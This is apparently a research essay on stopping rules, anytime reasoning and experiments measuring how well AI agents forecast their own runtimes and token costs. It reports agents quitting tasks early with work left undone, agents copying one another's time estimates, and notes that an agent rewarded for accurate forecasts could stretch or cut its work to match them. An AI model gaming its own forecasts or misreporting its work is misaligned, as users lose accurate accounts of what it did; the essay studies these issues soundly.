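In general, the contract of length 2^*k* ends at time 2^(*k*+1) − 1, and the longest one finished before it has length 2^(*k*−1). The ratio of that time to that length is 4 − 1/2^(*k*−1), which approaches 4 but never reaches it. If the interruption comes after the first unit of time, the user gets a result at least as good as running a single contract for a quarter of the elapsed time would have given. Bernstein and colleagues call this factor the acceleration ratio, because a computer four times as fast would make up for the loss.

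The loss is a factor of 4 in time, and its effect on quality depends on the profile. With the profile above, measured in minutes, an algorithm interrupted just before minute 15 returns the four-minute result, with a quality of 0.33 instead of 0.78. If interrupted just before minute 63, it returns the 16-minute result, with a quality of 0.80 instead of nearly 1.

Doubling is the best growth rate. If each contract is *c* times as long as the last, the ratio approaches *c*²/(*c* − 1), which is 4.5 for *c* = 1.5, 4 for *c* = 2 and 4.5 for *c* = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that irregular schedules can't get below 4 either. Bernstein and colleagues give a proof for any number of processors, which becomes short when there is only one.

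Let *H*(*k*) be the total length of the first *k* contracts and *r* the acceleration ratio. We can assume that each contract is longer than the one before, since a shorter one would add nothing. Just before contract *k* + 1 ends, the elapsed time is *H*(*k* + 1), and the best available result comes from contract *k*, whose length is *H*(*k*) − *H*(*k* − 1). So

*H*(*k* + 1) ≤ *r* × [*H*(*k*) − *H*(*k* − 1)].

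Now write *P*(*k*) for *H*(*k* + 1)/*H*(*k*), the factor by which the total grows with the next contract. Dividing both sides by *H*(*k*) gives

*P*(*k*) ≤ *r* × [1 − 1/*P*(*k* − 1)].

Suppose *r* were less than 4. For any growth factor *c*, the difference between *c* and *r*(1 − 1/*c*) is (*c*² − *rc* + *r*)/*c*, which is always positive when *r* is below 4. Each growth factor would then have to be smaller than the previous one. The decline could not level off at any value, so the factors would eventually fall below 1, which is impossible because the total time only grows. When *r* is exactly 4, the growth factors can settle at 2, as they do with doubling.

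Running contracts in parallel reduces the loss. With *m* processors, the best possible ratio is (*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*)/*m*, which is 2.60 for two processors, 2.12 for three and 1.40 for ten. But a user who pays by the token pays for every agent. With three agents running at once, their total working time can be more than six times that of the contract whose result the user receives.

The factor of 4 also assumes no knowledge of when the interruption will come. Zilberstein and colleagues show how to calculate a better sequence of contracts when the user can give probabilities for the deadline and the profile is known. The construction starts every contract from scratch, so it discards useful work, as restarts do.

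### When to check progress

Someone who checks the results during a run can stop early when progress is unusually fast and give up when further progress is unlikely. Making these decisions requires a profile that depends on the current state. Hansen and Zilberstein use the probability of reaching quality *q*′ after a further time Δ*t*, given that the current quality is *q*. They assume this probability depends only on the current quality, not on how the algorithm reached it.

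The simple rule for giving up, to continue while the benefit of the next step outweighs the time and resources it uses, can be used here too. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that it is optimal when checking uses no time or resources, the expected gain shrinks as quality rises, and each further minute lowers the value of the result by at least as much as the last. An algorithm by Horvitz and John Breese doesn't meet the second condition, because its results hardly improve at first and then improve substantially. The rule can stop such an algorithm just before the substantial improvement, as it can with the agent that waits for a three-hour build.

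Dynamic programming avoids this mistake by working backwards from the last possible moment. If *U*(*q*, *t*) is the value of stopping with quality *q* at time *t*, after subtracting the cost of time, then the value of being in that state is

*V*(*q*, *t*) = max{*U*(*q*, *t*), Σ P(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*)}

where the first option is to stop and the second is to continue for one step. At the deadline *V* equals *U*. From there one can calculate *V* for the step before, then for the step before that, until the start. The result is a table that gives the better option for every combination of quality and time. Computing it takes a number of operations proportional to the number of time steps times the square of the number of quality levels, and all of this happens before the run.

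Suppose an agent is making a program faster. The result is worth $0 at first and can rise to $50 and then to $100. In each hour it rises by one level with probability one half, an hour costs $10, and the deadline is three hours away. With free checks, the expected value from each state, not counting money already spent, is:

| Current value | 1 hour left | 2 hours left | 3 hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
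| $100 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| $50 | $65.00 | $72.50 | $76.25 |
| $0 | $15.00 | $30.00 | $41.25 |

For example, with one hour left and a value of $50, continuing is worth (0.5 × $100) + (0.5 × $50) − $10 = $65. The best policy is to continue until the value reaches $100 or time runs out. This policy is worth $41.25 at the start. Running for three hours without checking is worth $38.75, so free checks add only $2.50.

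Checking often has a cost, since measuring the program's speed may mean running it on a large test set, or a person may have to read a report. Hansen and Zilberstein add a fixed cost *C* for each check. The policy then specifies, for every state, how much longer to run and whether to check at the end of that time or stop without checking. In the example, a check after the first hour is never worth paying for, because the value can only be $0 or $50 then and the agent should continue in either case. After two hours there is a one-in-four chance that the value has already reached $100, in which case a check saves the last $10. The check is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than $2.50. If it costs more, the agent should run for three hours and stop.

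### Agent tasks with and without a score

This method requires that the quality of the work can be measured during the run, that a profile exists from earlier runs on similar tasks, and that more time improves the result, at least on average. Optimization tasks with an automatic score, such as making a program faster, improving a model's accuracy or shortening a schedule, come closest to meeting these requirements. The harness can record the score after every version and return the best version if a later one is worse. Saved versions also protect against an interruption in the middle of an edit, which might otherwise leave a program that doesn't run.

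Even with a score, it can be hard to tell how much improvement is left. Hansen and Zilberstein give the example of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The shortest tour might have length 100 for one set and 250 for another, so a current tour of length 250 could be far from optimal or already optimal. The gap between the current tour and the shortest one would predict further progress better than the current length does, but nobody knows that gap while the search is running.

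Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, found the same problem with agents, and a partial solution. They used recorded runs from two benchmarks that score intermediate versions out of 100. 665 runs came from AutoLab, whose 36 research and engineering tasks have budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and 724 came from FrontierSWE, whose software tasks have a 20-hour limit. The records included the scores and their times, so the researchers could calculate, without rerunning the agents, what a stopping rule would have achieved.

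Agents judged poorly when to stop. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of the budget. Agents tended to stop just after submitting a version, even if it hadn't improved the score. Other runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores when the agent stopped, but kept going, gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline.

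Headroom, the gap between a run's best score and a reference level for the task, best predicted the size of the next improvement. A long stretch without progress made an improvement in the next step less likely but didn't make it smaller. In one example, two runs by the same model had both gone about a tenth of the budget without progress. The one at 65 points later gained 22.7 more, and the one at 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops every stalled run would have treated both alike.

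Zheng and colleagues then built a controller much like the simple rule above. Its reference score is the 75th percentile of other models' runs on the task. It uses those models' runs on all tasks to estimate how much a run with the current headroom and elapsed time will gain over the next 10% of the budget. It stops the run if the expected gain per unit of time is too low, and starts a new one if the agent quits early. Using half of a task's budget on average, the controller scored 5.9 points higher on AutoLab and 5.4 higher on FrontierSWE than the best of several simpler strategies, which the researchers had tuned on the same data.

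In one variation, the controller used the raw score instead of headroom, and its advantage fell to 2.5 and 0.9 points, as the example of the tours would suggest. In another, the researchers used other models' runs to set a time limit for each task in advance, and the changes were −0.3 and +0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero. On these tasks, the useful information about when to stop came mostly from the run itself.

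The gains would be somewhat smaller in practice, because the calculation leaves out the time that scoring and restarting take. It also assumes that agents would work the same way with a shorter official budget. Setting the reference level requires other models' runs on the same task, which most users don't have. When the researchers used the highest possible score as the reference instead, the controller still gained 2.4 points on AutoLab, but on FrontierSWE most scores are too far below the maximum for this to help.

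Restarting agents that had quit helped only when the harness kept the best result, which raised scores 4.4 and 3.5 points above the single-run scores. When the harness returned the last attempt's final state, scores fell 7.7 and 8.6 points below the single-run scores.

The theory fits much less well when a repair either works or fails. In any one run, quality stays at 0 until the bug is gone and then jumps to 1. Averaging over many runs gives a profile that is only the share of runs that have succeeded by each time, which is the same distribution used in the rules for giving up. A user who stops when this average is 0.6 gets a working program in 60% of cases and nothing in the rest. The number of tests passed is an unreliable measure of partial quality, because a program that passes nine of ten tests can be as useless as the original, and a good repair may break several tests on the way.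 Quality can also fall after success if the agent keeps editing and breaks correct work.

Research reports and literature reviews fall in between. A half-finished review is often useful, but an expert may need an hour to judge it, so the best policy under the monitoring model is to make few checks.

### Cutting a model's reasoning short

Within a single call, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before it answers. It would be an anytime algorithm if it could still give a good answer when these steps were cut off at any point. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), using mathematics and programming problems and open models such as Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded a model's full reasoning, then cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its length and made the model answer.

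Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning, so the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms. But when their reasoning was cut off early on hard problems, they sometimes kept reasoning in the answer, including in code comments, which made answers up to ten times as long as usual. A limit on reasoning tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on total tokens or time.

Asking a model to hurry was riskier on hard problems. Wu and colleagues inserted a request to answer faster and let the model continue reasoning. Some models then stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, a failure they call "panic". Accuracy fell by up to 30%. When the request came near the end of the reasoning, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it.

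These models had no special training for interruptions. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, provided some. The usual training rewards a model for a correct answer after its complete reasoning. Qi and colleagues instead cut each piece of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had the model answer at each point, and rewarded it for the weighted average

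Σ *P*(*b*) × *r*(*b*),

where *r*(*b*) is the score of the answer after *b* tokens and *P*(*b*) is the weight of that budget. With equal weights, this approximates the area under the performance profile. A model that finds the answer early collects the reward at every later point as well.

They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five other sets. Anytime accuracy is the average over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens, and final accuracy is the result at 8,000:

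| Training | Anytime accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard method (GRPO) | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| New method, reward only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| New method, equal weights for all four budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The new method gained 3.0 points of anytime accuracy over the standard one, but only 1.1 of them came from rewarding early answers. The rest came from other changes, including separate training in how to answer from incomplete reasoning and a less noisy estimate of which steps had helped. Rewarding early answers lowered accuracy at the full budget by only 0.2 points.

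Prompting can also help. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) showed models equally long examples of better and worse reasoning that the same models had written earlier. They tested seven models on trip planning, mathematics and science questions. A trip plan can earn partial credit because its quality is the share of the user's requirements it meets, such as the number of cities and the days in each. Their measure, the Anytime Index, is the area under the curve of quality against tokens, scaled to a maximum of 100. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the examples raised the index for all seven models, by 1.1 to 11.1 points.

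However, the index can hide a failure to improve with time. At each budget, it uses the best average score reached so far, so its curve can't fall even if the answers get worse. Without the examples, GPT-OSS-20B had an index of 58.2 on the science questions but a final accuracy of 28.4%, below its average of 43.5% across all budgets. A user who gave this model more time would have received worse answers, and couldn't have told that an earlier answer was better without knowing the correct one.

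## Experiments: asking agents how long a task will take

The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent for one. In the largest test so far, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents the text of each AgentTime task and asked, "How long will it take you to complete this task?", requiring an answer in minutes. Each agent did the task once in a separate session, with no requested duration and no time limit. That session didn't include the forecast, so the agent couldn't speed up or slow down to match it.

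The 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from multiple-choice science questions to office work on a computer, software projects and automated research. Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, all at the highest reasoning setting. Sol and Astra gave a forecast for every task, and Fable gave one for 216.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts too high | Forecast ÷ runtime (geometric mean) | Typical factor | Slope |
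|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |

All three agents had the same median forecast, although Sol typically finished in less than half of Fable's time. Most of Sol's larger error is a consistent overestimate, which a user could correct by dividing every forecast by 3. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this would reduce Sol's typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, assuming the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve. That assumption implies that 82% of Sol's forecasts are too high, close to the actual 83%. Similar corrections would hardly help the other two agents, whose typical errors would still be factors of about 2.5 and 2.8.

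The remaining error is large scatter. Under the same assumption, when Fable forecasts 15 minutes, the run takes between about 2 and 80 minutes in 90% of cases. That is precise enough to tell a quick question from a day's work, but not to plan around a deadline. Some of the scatter is chance, because each agent ran each task only once.

The size of the bias also depends on which tasks are in the test. In August 2026, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier report from the same project, found that Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of 3 and Sol by a factor of 7. Errors were largest on short tasks, and forecasts came close to real runtimes only for tasks of several hours. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, supplied 60 of the 235 tasks in August and 28 of the 222 in October. Sol's overestimate fell from a factor of 7 to a factor of 3 even though it was the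 same model in both studies, probably in part because the October test had a smaller share of these short questions. The fall from 3 for Fable 5 to 1.3 for Fable 5.1 is therefore weak evidence that the newer model forecasts better.

Unfinished work doesn't explain the overestimates. Agents often stop before the work is complete, so a forecast could be right for the whole job but too long for the part the agent did. The August report tested this by keeping only the 260 runs that scored at least 95%. In those runs, Fable 5 still overestimated by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by a factor of 9.9.

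### A steady bias and a flat guess

Two forecasters can have the same typical factor for different reasons. Suppose one run takes 30 minutes and another takes four and a half hours. Anna forecasts 90 minutes and 13.5 hours, and Ben forecasts 90 minutes both times. Both miss by a factor of 3 each time, so both have a typical factor of 3. Dividing Anna's forecasts by 3 makes them perfect, but no such correction helps Ben, because his forecasts contain no information about which run will be longer. The slope distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 for Anna and 0 for Ben.

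In AgentTime, the agents' forecasts resemble Anna's with a lot of noise added. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found forecasts much closer to Ben's. They used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex had to print an estimate as the first line of their output before starting the task. Both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks.

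| Agent | Mean forecast | Mean runtime | Range of runtimes | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 99 min | 85 min | 10–177 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 min | 17.5 min | 5–38 min | 1% | 0.19 |

With a slope of 0.24, a run that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. Opus's forecasts were much closer than GPT-5.5's here mostly by luck, since its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. On tasks that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

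The two studies used different models, but they also used different tasks, which alone could explain much of the gap between slopes of 0.2 and 0.9. AgentTime mixes exam questions with software projects, so a model can get a fairly high slope just by recognising the kind of task. ProgramBench tasks are all of one kind, so a forecaster has to distinguish hard programs from harder ones. Chance variation in runtime also lowers the slope more in ProgramBench. It always keeps the slope below 1, even for a forecaster who knows every task's average runtime, and its effect is larger when those averages are close together. A user who mostly gives an agent one kind of work should therefore expect its forecasts to distinguish long tasks from short ones less well than the AgentTime slopes suggest.

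### Short tasks and apparent difficulty

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* tested older models on much shorter work. Its 68 tasks included writing code, summarising texts and solving puzzles, and most took between 1 and 90 seconds. Each was a single request to a model, without tools. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, which Garikaparthi ran on his own hardware.

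| Model | Median of forecast ÷ runtime | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The small models' medians are closer to 1, but their forecasts had no significant correlation with the real times. OLMo's forecasts were slightly too long for trivial tasks and less than half the real time for very hard ones. They seem to have been guesses, and the real times happened to fall in the same range because OLMo generates more slowly.

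A user choosing between two tasks only needs to know which will take longer. The models almost always got this right on randomly chosen pairs, because the durations often differed by a factor of 2 to 4 and simple rules such as "code takes longer than summaries" usually worked. Garikaparthi then built 26 pairs on which such rules should fail. The four models were right on 46% to 58% of these, about the same as random guessing.

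Eleven of the 26 pairs were counter-intuitive, in that the task labeled harder finished sooner. For example, a simple programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly trivial task of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11 pairs, or 18%. Random guessing would get two or fewer right 3.3% of the time, so the result suggests that GPT-5 judged duration by apparent difficulty.

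The evidence for this is thin, though. Only one of the four models showed the effect, and the other three scored between 45% and 55% on the same pairs. In four of the pairs, the two times differed by less than 10%. In one of those four, the harder task was slightly slower on average and counted as faster only because it was faster in most of the repeated trials. Garikaparthi also chose the pairs because the difficulty rule fails on them. These pairs can show that a model uses the rule, but the near-perfect results on random pairs show that the rule usually works.

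He also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks as agents with a command line, Python and a text editor, such as building a web page or repairing a project with several files. GPT-5 completed each task in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 5.9 to 26 times too long, typically 9.1 times. GPT-4o's forecasts were more than ten times too long for two tasks that it finished within 12 seconds, and within a factor of 2.5 for the other four. The paper summarises the errors as 5 to 10 times, which fits five of GPT-5's six runs but none of GPT-4o's.

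Those four runs failed after 609 to 616 seconds. Such similar times suggest that a ten-minute limit ended them, in which case their forecasts can't be scored. That leaves eight usable runs from two models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The AgentTime results are much stronger evidence about agents, but both studies found that forecasts for work lasting seconds were several times too long.

### Human durations

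The human-written text that language models learn from mostly gives durations for tasks done by people. *coding agents sense of time*, an essay about programming with agents, attributes much of the error in agents' time estimates to this. In its opening illustration, Claude Code estimates that a feature will take "3-4 weeks" and then finishes it in eleven minutes.

The agents Fable 5 and Sol estimate longer times for a human professional than for themselves, so they don't simply repeat human durations. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them in 4,100 fresh sessions how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Changing "complete" to "finish" moved the answers by only about 10%, so the wording doesn't explain the difference.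 For one task, rewriting the programming-language implementation LuaJIT, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, which is about two years of full-time work.

The models expected to be about ten times as fast as a professional on long tasks, but no faster on short ones. The August report found the largest overestimates on short tasks, as one would expect if the models fall back on human durations there. Relying on human durations probably explains a good part of the error on short tasks and much less of it on long ones.

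The essay puts the gap between estimates and reality at one to three orders of magnitude, far above the typical factors of 2.6 to 3.8 in AgentTime. The essay's examples are striking cases, which people are more likely to write about. They also come from project plans that don't specify who will do the work, so an estimate like "API endpoints (1 week)" may be reasonable for a human team. A user who wants to know when the agent will finish should ask how long the agent itself will take.

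### Serving speed and stopping habits

Another source of error is the serving speed, which the model can't observe. In Garikaparthi's example, 200 tokens of code may take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through a provider's service and 20 on a home computer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models can partly convert token counts into elapsed time when they judge how long a dialogue lasted, and that this varied with model size and reasoning ability. But a model can't work out the speed of a particular service from a rough sense of typical speed.

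Two experiments varied the amount of work agents did on the same tasks. Garikaparthi ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort. Its median forecast was 7.8 times too long at the minimal level and 3.8 times too long at the high level. The error shrank mainly because longer reasoning raised the actual time closer to the forecast. The August report compared harnesses and found that Fable and Sol gave much the same forecasts in Claude Code as in Codex, although Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code. The forecasts seem to depend on the task description and only a little on how the agent will do the task.

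Qwen3-8B is a partial exception. With its thinking mode on, it wrote three to five times as many tokens, and the median of forecast divided by runtime fell from 0.78 to 0.59. Garikaparthi concludes that the model's forecasts don't account for its reasoning time. But if the forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio should have fallen to about 0.2, so they must have grown too, though by less than the runtime did.

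An agent's not knowing its own speed can't fully explain its errors either. If it knew how much it would write and misjudged only its speed, its forecasts would all be wrong by about the same factor on tasks where generating text takes most of the time. That could produce a steady bias like Sol's, but not the scatter that remains after the bias is removed. To explain the scatter, the agent must also be misjudging how much work it will do.

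In a second ProgramBench study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 5 and Sol to forecast how long tasks would take, given either the task text alone, the text and the program's documentation, or both plus a working environment in which they could try things out. More information didn't consistently reduce either agent's errors, and Sol predicted longer times with each addition. People's estimates also tend to rise when they break a job into more parts, which increases the error if the estimate was already too high.

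Sol's runs show why inspecting the program helped so little. Sol stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the program, while Opus 5 had a median runtime of 93 minutes and passed 96.8% of the tests to Sol's 82.0%. Inspection can show how much work a complete copy would need, but not that Sol tends to stop after half an hour. On these tasks, anyone who had timed a few of Sol's earlier runs could have forecast the next one better than Sol did.

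### Estimates after a run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 AgentTime tasks and asked each agent how long its own run had taken. This tests whether an agent can judge the length of work it has already done. When the agents could call a tool that returned the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. They were nearly as good when the agents simply continued the finished session, where Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. Neither turning off all tools nor sending the model a reconstructed transcript made much difference.

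The researchers then removed timestamps and other signs of time from the transcripts. Sol's typical factor rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. The agents had evidently been reading the time from the transcripts. Every transcript the researchers examined contained such cues, including test reports stating how long the tests took and file listings showing when files were changed.

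However, the stripped transcripts also lacked the models' reasoning, so missing time cues weren't the only handicap. Reasoning is nearly all of the work on a GPQA question, and without it there is little left to show how long the work took. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from these questions. Without them, the typical factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Those figures come from 13 tasks. Astra also gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies, so the researchers had to ask again for a best guess.

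The models in Garikaparthi's experiment had no time cues and estimated durations poorly. GPT-4o estimated that its single answers had taken 42 seconds when they had taken 8, and after a ten-minute agent run it answered "30 seconds".

In a preliminary set of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with runtime slightly more strongly than the agents' own reports after the run did. The correlations were 0.91 for the event count and 0.86 for the reports in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex. This suggests that the agents' sense of duration may be little more than a sense of how much has happened.

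Agents also copy estimates from one another. The August report studied AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers. After an agent had seen another's estimate of a duration, its own came within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it had not seen an estimate. In one episode, an agent reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third adopted it. Agreement among agents in the same conversation is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right.

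### The planning fallacy

People usually err in the opposite direction. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final theses. On average the students forecast 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. Their average forecast was only 48.6 days even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible. The averages leave out four students who hadn't finished when the records ended, so the real delay was larger.

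The students' forecasts still had a correlation of 0.77 with the real times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Like Sol, they had a steady bias, but they underestimated the times instead of overestimating them.

Buehler and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud and found that they mostly imagined how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken before. Models did something similar when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them to explain their forecasts of how long they would take themselves. They listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. Imagining the steps leads people to underestimate, because they leave out interruptions and competing duties. Agents don't have those, but they may overestimate by assuming each step takes as long as it would take a human.

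Task length also accounts for some of the contrast between human and agent forecasts. *Backward planning*, a study of ways to improve human forecasts, cites research in which people underestimated personal, academic and work-related tasks. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People overestimated those that took less than about 2 minutes and underestimated the long ones, both in advance and from memory. People and agents therefore both overestimate tasks of a few seconds. The AgentTime forecasts differ from human ones mainly on longer tasks, where the agents show no comparable tendency to guess too low.

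Software developers are a closer comparison. According to Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026), 66% of human estimates for tasks of a few hours are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 1.8. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, Fable 5.1 would be within a factor of two on about 44% of AgentTime tasks and within a factor of four on about 75%. The comparison somewhat favors the developers, because their tasks cover a narrower range and a person who has promised to finish in three hours can reduce the work to fit.

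### Feedback and training

In another study, Buehler and colleagues found that the optimistic bias behind the planning fallacy disappeared when they told participants to connect relevant past experiences with their forecasts. An agent in a fresh session has no past experiences to use unless someone puts them into its context.

Garikaparthi tested on a very small scale whether feedback improves an agent's forecasts. GPT-5 forecast how long five tasks would take and then did them, overestimating by a factor of 13.2 on average. After he told it how far off it had been on one task, the average fell to 2.3 on five new tasks. The new tasks may have been easier to forecast, and some forecasts were still wrong by a factor of 2 to 4. But the improvement is large enough to justify a test that compares agents with and without feedback on the same tasks. Both Garikaparthi and the essay on coding agents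 recommend keeping a log of real durations. The essay suggests adding recent entries to the agent's context, which would also help keep forecasts current when the model or serving speed changes.

Training could go further, but existing work on time has aimed at other skills. *Timely Machine* (2026) gave models a timer they could consult while reasoning and trained them with a reward that included 0.5 for a correct answer and a weight of 0.4 for using the available time. The timer multiplied the real time by a factor and added noise, so that the models would learn to cope with different speeds. This teaches a model to read a clock and pace itself, which is a different skill from forecasting how long a task will take. GPT-6 Astra is much better at pacing itself than at forecasting, typically missing a requested duration by a factor of 1.18 but its own forecasts by a factor of 2.9.

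Training data for forecasts would be easy to collect, since a harness can time every run and compare the result with the agent's forecast. But an agent rewarded for accurate forecasts could stretch the work or cut it short to match its forecast if it did both in the same session. Using separate sessions, as in AgentTime, prevents this. The trained model would still learn how fast one setup runs and when it stops, so its forecasts could become wrong if the provider changed the hardware or the user changed the harness.

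## Experiments: asking agents how many tokens a task will use

Tokens should be easier for an agent to forecast than minutes, because it only has to judge how much work it will do, regardless of serving speed. Bai and colleagues tested token forecasts on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Eight models attempted every problem four times in OpenHands, for a total of 16,000 runs. In separate sessions, the same agents forecast how many tokens they would need. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

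### How much repeated runs differ

Each model ran each problem four times, and on average the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. The 30-fold difference mentioned earlier is the extreme. Averaged over runs and models, the problem that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the problem that used the fewest. Token use varied most from run to run on problems that used many tokens.

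Even a forecaster who knew a task's typical token count exactly would typically miss a single run by a factor of about 1.3. This estimate assumes that the logarithms of the task's token counts follow a bell curve. A twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four runs then implies that about two-thirds of runs fall within a factor of 1.4 of the typical count.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, repeated fewer tasks more times and found slightly less variation. He gave Kimi K3 five SWE-bench Verified problems, each with twelve different descriptions and at three levels of reasoning effort, and ran every combination 15 times. In a typical combination, about two-thirds of runs had costs within a factor of 1.34 of the middle. The description changed the average cost but not this spread. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user wants raised the cost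 by 30% on average, and by 13% to 115% depending on the task. Detailed instructions can therefore make a run cheaper without making its cost easier to predict in relative terms. Reasoning effort affected cost more than the description did, with the highest setting costing 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as the lowest.

If runtimes vary about as much as token counts, chance explains little of the error in agents' time forecasts. Fable 5.1's forecasts of its own runtimes were typically off by a factor of 2.6. Chance variation as large as that in token counts would account for less than a tenth of the variance in those errors on a logarithmic scale.

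Token use varies even between single calls to a model. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps in hidden "thinking" tokens, which users pay for as output. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 competition mathematics problems to three models six times with identical prompts. On average, the longest answer to a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest.

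| Model | Average standard deviation, relative to the mean | Largest ratio of longest to shortest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38% | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues report an overall average of 29%, somewhat above the mean of these three figures, and conclude that even a perfect forecaster would be off by at least 29% on average. But a standard deviation gives extra weight to large deviations, so the average error would be smaller, about 23% if the counts follow a bell curve.

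Variation within calls can't explain much of the difference between agent runs. If 30 calls with the same average length each varied independently by 29%, their total would vary by only about 5%, because high and low values mostly cancel out. Agent runs differ far more than that, probably because they take different numbers of calls. In the 2,390 successful runs that Smékal analysed, the log of the number of calls and the log of the cost had a correlation of 0.95. A forecaster therefore mainly has to predict the number of calls.

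### Which tasks and runs are expensive

Human ratings of difficulty are a weak guide to token use. Bai and colleagues compared the tokens each problem used with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need, grouped as under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. Kendall's correlation, which measures how often two rankings put pairs in the same order, was 0.32. With no ties, this would mean that the task rated harder used more tokens in 66% of pairs. Among the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

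Using more tokens didn't reliably make agents more successful either. When the researchers ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files again. A spending limit could still lower accuracy, since a long run may have met a difficulty that a shorter run avoided by luck.

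Some models consistently used far more tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models' ranking by token use was about the same on the 230 problems that all eight solved as on the 100 that none solved. A model's past token use therefore helps to forecast its use on new problems, even if nobody knows whether it will solve them. All the models tended to use more tokens on the problems that none solved, but the increase was under half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, compared with about 2 million for Kimi K2.

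### Where the tokens go

Bai and colleagues found that a repair used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Almost all of the extra tokens were input. In Sonnet 4.5's runs, exploring the code and fixing it took 64% of the calls, and re-reading cached text was the largest cost in every phase.

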